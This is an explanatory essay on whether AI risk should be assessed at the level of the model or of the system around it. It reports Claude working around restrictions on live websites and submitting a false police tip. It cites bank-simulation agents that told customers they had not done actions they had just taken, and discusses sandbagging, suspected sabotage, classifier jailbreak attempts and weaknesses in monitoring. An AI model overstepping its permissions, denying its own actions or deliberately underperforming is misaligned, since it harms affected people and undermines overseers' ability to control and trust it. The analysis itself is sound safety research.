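In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. It had submitted a sensitive form when it should have stopped, and had got around restrictions on software and data. Anthropic judged the real-world effects to be minimal. No customer was using Claude in these cases, but it was working inside a complete system with tools and permissions.

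Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them more than two months later. They responded that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

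Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This behavior comes from training, which Anthropic is changing. But the model could affect real websites only because the system gave it live access to them.

Persistence also seems a poor explanation of the Philadelphia case. Anthropic had asked Claude to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and filling in a form is an obvious task to choose. The instructions were probably as much at fault as the model. The form would not have reached anyone if Claude had been working on a copy of the website.

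*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quickest remedy was to suspend live internet access in its internal evaluations. The suspension will last until the company is confident that it can control its agents, according to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), an article in Ukrainian. The same article reports that Anthropic thinks its alignment training isn't yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and operating a computer.

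Removing a permission works immediately, whatever made the model misbehave, but it does not change the weights. A ban inside Anthropic therefore does not protect customers who let the same models use the web. Those customers depend on the new training or on their own limits, and formal risk assessments also have to account for this difference.

### How much incident reports can establish

If a company reverses a single change and a failure stops, that is good evidence that the changed part can cause such a failure, but it doesn't show how often that part is the cause. Investigators will find faulty updates more easily than weaknesses a model has had since its release, because an update has a date and an earlier version to compare it with. They also have little reason to look for failures that nobody noticed. Anthropic's figures for misrouted requests are unusually precise, but they measure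 how far one bug spread, not how common serving bugs are.

Companies also wrote most of these accounts, using records that outsiders can't inspect. A company has a commercial reason to blame a part it can quickly replace, as xAI did, because customers may otherwise lose confidence in the model. OpenAI's report on GPT-4o is more believable in this respect, since OpenAI blamed its own training and its decision to overrule expert testers' doubts.

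*Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) describes claims users were making in November 2026 that Claude was silently sabotaging their projects, especially in machine learning. No investigation had settled these claims at the time. The suspicion has a precedent in the release of Claude Fable 5, when Anthropic disclosed that hidden safeguards would make the model less effective at some AI research. The safeguards could alter the prompt, adjust the numbers inside the network as it ran, or use a small set of extra trained weights. Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers objected. With Fable 5.2, it instead limited certain AI research skills during training to about the level of Claude Opus 5.5.

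A user whose project failed can't easily tell whether the cause was a hidden safeguard, a skill that training held back, or an ordinary mistake. An agent that takes too much initiative can also look like a saboteur, as Breunig's title suggests. Asking Claude won't settle the matter, because a model can write a convincing apology whether or not it did what the user suspects, and Breunig warns that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything.

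## Risk assessments of a model and of the system built on it

After Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations, the risk would have been lower in an assessment of the whole system but unchanged in an assessment of the model, because Anthropic could reconnect the same weights to the internet at any time. Researchers disagree about which assessment should come first.

### The case for assessing the system

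In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is a phishing email, which may only tell the recipient that a payment is due and ask them to click a link. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which is not part of the model's input. A model that reliably refused to help with phishing would also have to refuse to write ordinary business emails. Email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses are a better defense because they can check the link itself.

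They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to rule out ever helping. A company that runs a closed model can do better by reviewing the hundreds of requests from one account together and suspending the account if they form a suspicious pattern.

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software, so a single model is a poor target for regulation (2025).

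The phishing argument depends on the model lacking context, so it was stronger for the chatbots of 2024 than it is for today's agents. An agent that researches a victim, writes the email and builds the fake web page has most of that context. But an attacker can still split the work into separate conversations that each look innocent.

### The case for assessing the model

A model can end up running outside the system that someone assessed. A thief can copy its weights, its developer can publish them, or a customer can connect the model to new tools. The original filters and permissions don't carry over, so a good result for the first system is weak evidence about the next one. Other developers can also copy a model's abilities without its weights, by training on its answers. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to train competing models this way on Claude's answers, and warns that such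 copies could have nearly the same abilities without the safeguards.

Dangerous abilities and dispositions also come from training. If a model has learned to write working attack software, or to act against its users as GPT-4o did after fine-tuning on insecure code, every product built on it starts with that problem. The developer can test for it once, before thousands of other companies build on the model. Most of those companies couldn't run the tests themselves.

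Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their argument is weaker here, because they wrote mainly about misuse. Missing context explains why a model helps a criminal who hides the purpose of a request, but not why a model would deceive an honest user. They also accept that developers should train models to refuse to produce some outputs, such as sexual images of children, because these are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

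Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements for either side don't help. This is right, but it leaves open how to tell which assessment a particular risk needs.

### Apollo Research's three kinds of capability

Apollo Research, a London organization that evaluates AI models, uses the term "affordances" for the resources and opportunities an AI has for affecting the world, such as internet access. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capability in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. Contextual capabilities are what the AI can do with its present affordances. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do by gaining more affordances, for example by persuading a user to help. Absolute capabilities are everything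 it could do in any setting.

Consider a model that knows how to break into a badly protected server.

| Kind of capability | Without internet access | With internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | It can write the attack program but can't run it against a real server | It can attack the server directly |
| Reachable | It can attack if it escapes its sandbox or persuades someone to run the program | It might also find passwords online or rent more computers |
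| Absolute | Whatever it could do with any tools and access | The same |

Cutting the connection removes a contextual capability and makes the attack harder to reach, but it doesn't change what the same weights could do in another system. Reachable capabilities are probably the hardest to assess, because they depend on how secure the sandbox is and how easily the users can be persuaded.

Apollo recommends an audit whenever someone proposes to change an AI's affordances. Under that rule, connecting the model to the internet would require a new assessment even if nobody had retrained it. The European Commission's test for modified models counts only training compute, so it would not detect this change.

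### Safety scores in four set-ups

The setting can affect a model's behavior as well as its ability, and two experiments from 2026 measured how much behavior changes. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models questions from four safety benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, agreeing with users to please them, and refusing the right requests. The models answered directly and in three scaffolds. One was a ReAct loop, and another had a second copy of the model criticize each answer. The third, map-reduce, split each question into smaller ones, had the model answer them separately and combined the results.

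| Set-up | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| No scaffold | 75.9% |
| ReAct | 75.1% |
| Critic | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% |

Gringras collected 62,808 trials and analyzed 60,112 of them after exclusions. A plan published in advance defined set-ups as equivalent if their scores differed by less than 2 points. ReAct and the critic met that standard, but map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

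Much of that loss probably came from missing answer options. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the options when it split a question up. In a test on 200 questions, restoring them recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4.

The question format itself mattered considerably. On one set of questions, models resisted the user's opinion 34% of the time when they had to pick an option and 53% when they answered freely. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, since software matched the multiple-choice answers to a key while another model judged the free-form answers.

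When the question format was held fixed, a scaffold made almost no difference. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without it. On open questions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without. But this scaffold was less disruptive than the map-reduce one in the main experiment, because it sent the whole question to three copies of the model and combined their answers. The result is good evidence that combining several full answers does little harm on average, but it doesn't show that splitting up a question is harmless.

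Gringras also reports that the scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. The benchmark's share is larger mainly because some benchmarks are much harder than others. A single scaffold that makes one more answer in every 14 unsafe can still account for only about half a percent of the variation, because each answer is either safe or unsafe and outcomes therefore vary a lot within any one set-up.

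Map-reduce hardly changed how often the models resisted users' opinions on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so 16.8 points less often and Llama 4 did so 18.8 points more often. On the bias test, the critic raised the share of correct "unknown" responses from 96.8% to 98.6% when a passage didn't contain the answer. But it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage did contain the answer, perhaps because it made the models too cautious.

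### Agents in a simulated bank

Gringras tested answers to questions, whereas Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested actions in a simulated bank where agents could refund fees, transfer money and cancel loans. Four models with downloadable weights each handled 156 customer cases in five scaffolds. A program checked what the agent had actually done or disclosed, and counted a case as correct only if the agent broke no rule and took every action the rules required.

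The five scaffolds' average scores across the four models ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1%. Scores for individual models varied more, as the results from three of the scaffolds show.

| Model | All rules in the prompt | Rules available only by search | All rules in the prompt, plus a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.7% | 82.1% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84.6% | 89.7% | 92.9% |
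| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.3% | 89.7% | 92.3% |

Qwen had the best score of the four models when the reviewer, a second copy of the same model, could block an action, but the worst when the rules were available only by search.

The exact rankings are uncertain. The models' margins of error overlap, and the test of whether scaffolds affected some models more than others fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Qwen's 11.5-point gap amounts to only 18 of the 156 cases. Huyut built the cases from 39 basic situations, each in four slightly different versions, so as few as five situations could account for the gap. Still, Qwen's score was lower with search than with the reviewer, and the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

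No scaffold stopped the agents from miscounting the 14 days that customers had to withdraw from a loan. The agents handled 67% to 71% of these cases correctly in every scaffold. The reviewer didn't help, presumably because it was the same model and made the same error. Ordinary software that counts the days would be a better safeguard.

The conversations also hid some of the violations. In 26% of them, according to two AI judges, the agent told the customer it had not done what it had just done. For example, it cancelled a loan after the deadline and then said the deadline had passed. A bank that checked only the conversation would record a correct refusal. The 26% figure is approximate, partly because the customers' follow-up messages were scripted and may have prompted the denial.

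### Why the two studies need not conflict

Gringras's and Huyut's data are compatible, although Gringras's result for ReAct and the critic may seem to contradict Huyut's title. Both studies found fairly small average differences between most scaffolds but larger differences for particular models. As with coding agents, the average can hide opposite effects on different models, and a bank that uses only one model gets that model's result rather than the average.

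In both studies, some of the clearest losses came from scaffolds that kept useful information from the model. Map-reduce dropped the answer options. In the bank study, agents that had to search for the rules broke them in 17.1% of cases when the search found no relevant section and in 10.3% when it found one.

Gringras's large sample is better evidence on whether common scaffolds generally lower scores on these benchmarks, but it can't show how an agent with access to customers' money will behave. Huyut's test is closer to that situation, but it covers only one invented bank and four medium-sized models with reasoning switched off. So a bank should use Huyut's method with its own model, rules and tools rather than rely on the published rankings.

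### One model released as Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners. Its system card describes them as "two configurations" of one model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of this class to be released to the public.

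The products differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying Claude's abilities. When they detect one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. In Mythos 5, the hacking safeguards are lifted for organizations that protect important software. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the hacking ones.

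The same weights therefore carry different risks of misuse. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, although nobody tried to evade them. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a jailbreak that would work on all kinds of requests and found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Preventing people from using Mythos 5 for hacking depends much more on choosing trustworthy partners and keeping their accounts secure.

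The biology safeguards fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction well. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate dangerous requests from useful ones, so it redirected most requests about biology and chemistry. It acknowledged that this would block harmless work but accepted that to release the model sooner.

The release still depended on assessing the model. Anthropic had to know what the model could do before deciding what the classifiers should block. It also tested Mythos 5 for deception and other misaligned behavior, and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model is the same. That inference is reasonable, though Gringras's results are a reason to check it in each set-up. If someone stole the weights, they could run the model without any classifier, and the difference between the two products would disappear.

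### Models with downloadable weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the controls that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5. It can't make people who run the model on their own computers use a classifier, and it can't suspend their accounts. It also can't keep records of their requests, as Anthropic does for 30 days with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Refusals trained into the weights remain, but users can often train them away, as researchers did with Llama 3. The developer should therefore assess the model without outside safeguards, and with the tools and extra training that a capable attacker could add.

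Other companies can still add their own safeguards. A bank that runs an open model on its own servers can limit which tools the model uses and check every action it takes. These safeguards protect the bank's customers but don't affect other copies of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. Such a rule could work for commercial hosts, but it would hardly stop a criminal group with its own hardware.

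They also recommend measuring marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other technology. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk by finding software flaws, but substantial risk by producing sexual images of people without their consent. The first judgment can't be assumed to hold for a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts largely because it can find and exploit such flaws. If someone published the weights of a model with similar abilities, its marginal risk would have to be assessed afresh.

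### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines both kinds of assessment. In its part on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, the report makes two claims about the models themselves. It argues that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. The report also relies on features of the system, including monitoring, sandboxes, code review and the security of the weights.

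The report treats catastrophic harm as less likely from customers' use than from use inside Anthropic, so the public product may not be the system that most needs assessing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

METR reviewed this part in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring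 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

A safety argument that relies mainly on a model's limited ability can quickly become outdated. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model with harmful aims, the ability to carry them out, and a failure of the safeguards. To use invented numbers, if the chances of these are 10%, 1% and 50%, each given the ones before, the overall chance is 0.05%. If a new model raises the chance of sufficient ability to 50%, the overall chance becomes 2.5%. The risk is 50 times as high, although neither the alignment training nor the safeguards got worse.

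Capability can also rise without new weights. In the AI Security Institute's tests, larger token budgets greatly extended the hacking tasks that models could complete. Starace found that stronger models don't reliably depend less on their scaffolds. A finding that a model isn't capable enough therefore needs rechecking when someone builds a better scaffold or allows a larger token budget.

Evidence that a model has low capability also depends partly on its alignment, because a misaligned model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. One limitation Anthropic lists in its report is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

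There are signs that the margin is shrinking for another risk, a catastrophe caused by automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more internal information, agreed that this risk was low for the models of 15 July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

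METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favors assessing a whole company regularly over assessing a model once when it is released publicly, at least for misalignment. This makes sense if the models doing the riskiest work are inside the company, where staff can change their scaffolds and permissions at any time.

### What a risk claim must name

"Fable 5 is low-risk" is too vague to test. Besides the harm in question, a useful claim has to name five things.

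| What to name | Why it matters | A change that calls for a new check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training determines abilities and dispositions | Fine-tuning, even on a small set of examples |
| Scaffold | It supplies information, tools and checks | Moving a bank's rules from the prompt to a search tool |
| Permissions | They limit what the AI can affect | Connecting an offline model to the internet |
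| Budget | More tokens allow longer and more difficult tasks | Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens |
| Users | Their aims, skills and access differ | Offering Mythos 5 to more organizations |

A testable version of the claim might be that Fable 5, with its current classifiers, a stated set of tools and at most 50 million tokens per task, gives the public no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 would. Finding one reliable way around the classifiers could disprove this.

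Evaluators can't test every combination of model and system, but they can reuse some results. If Anthropic gave Fable 5 a new tool, it could still use its earlier evidence about the model's knowledge, but it would have to check what the model can do with the tool and whether the classifiers still detect misuse.
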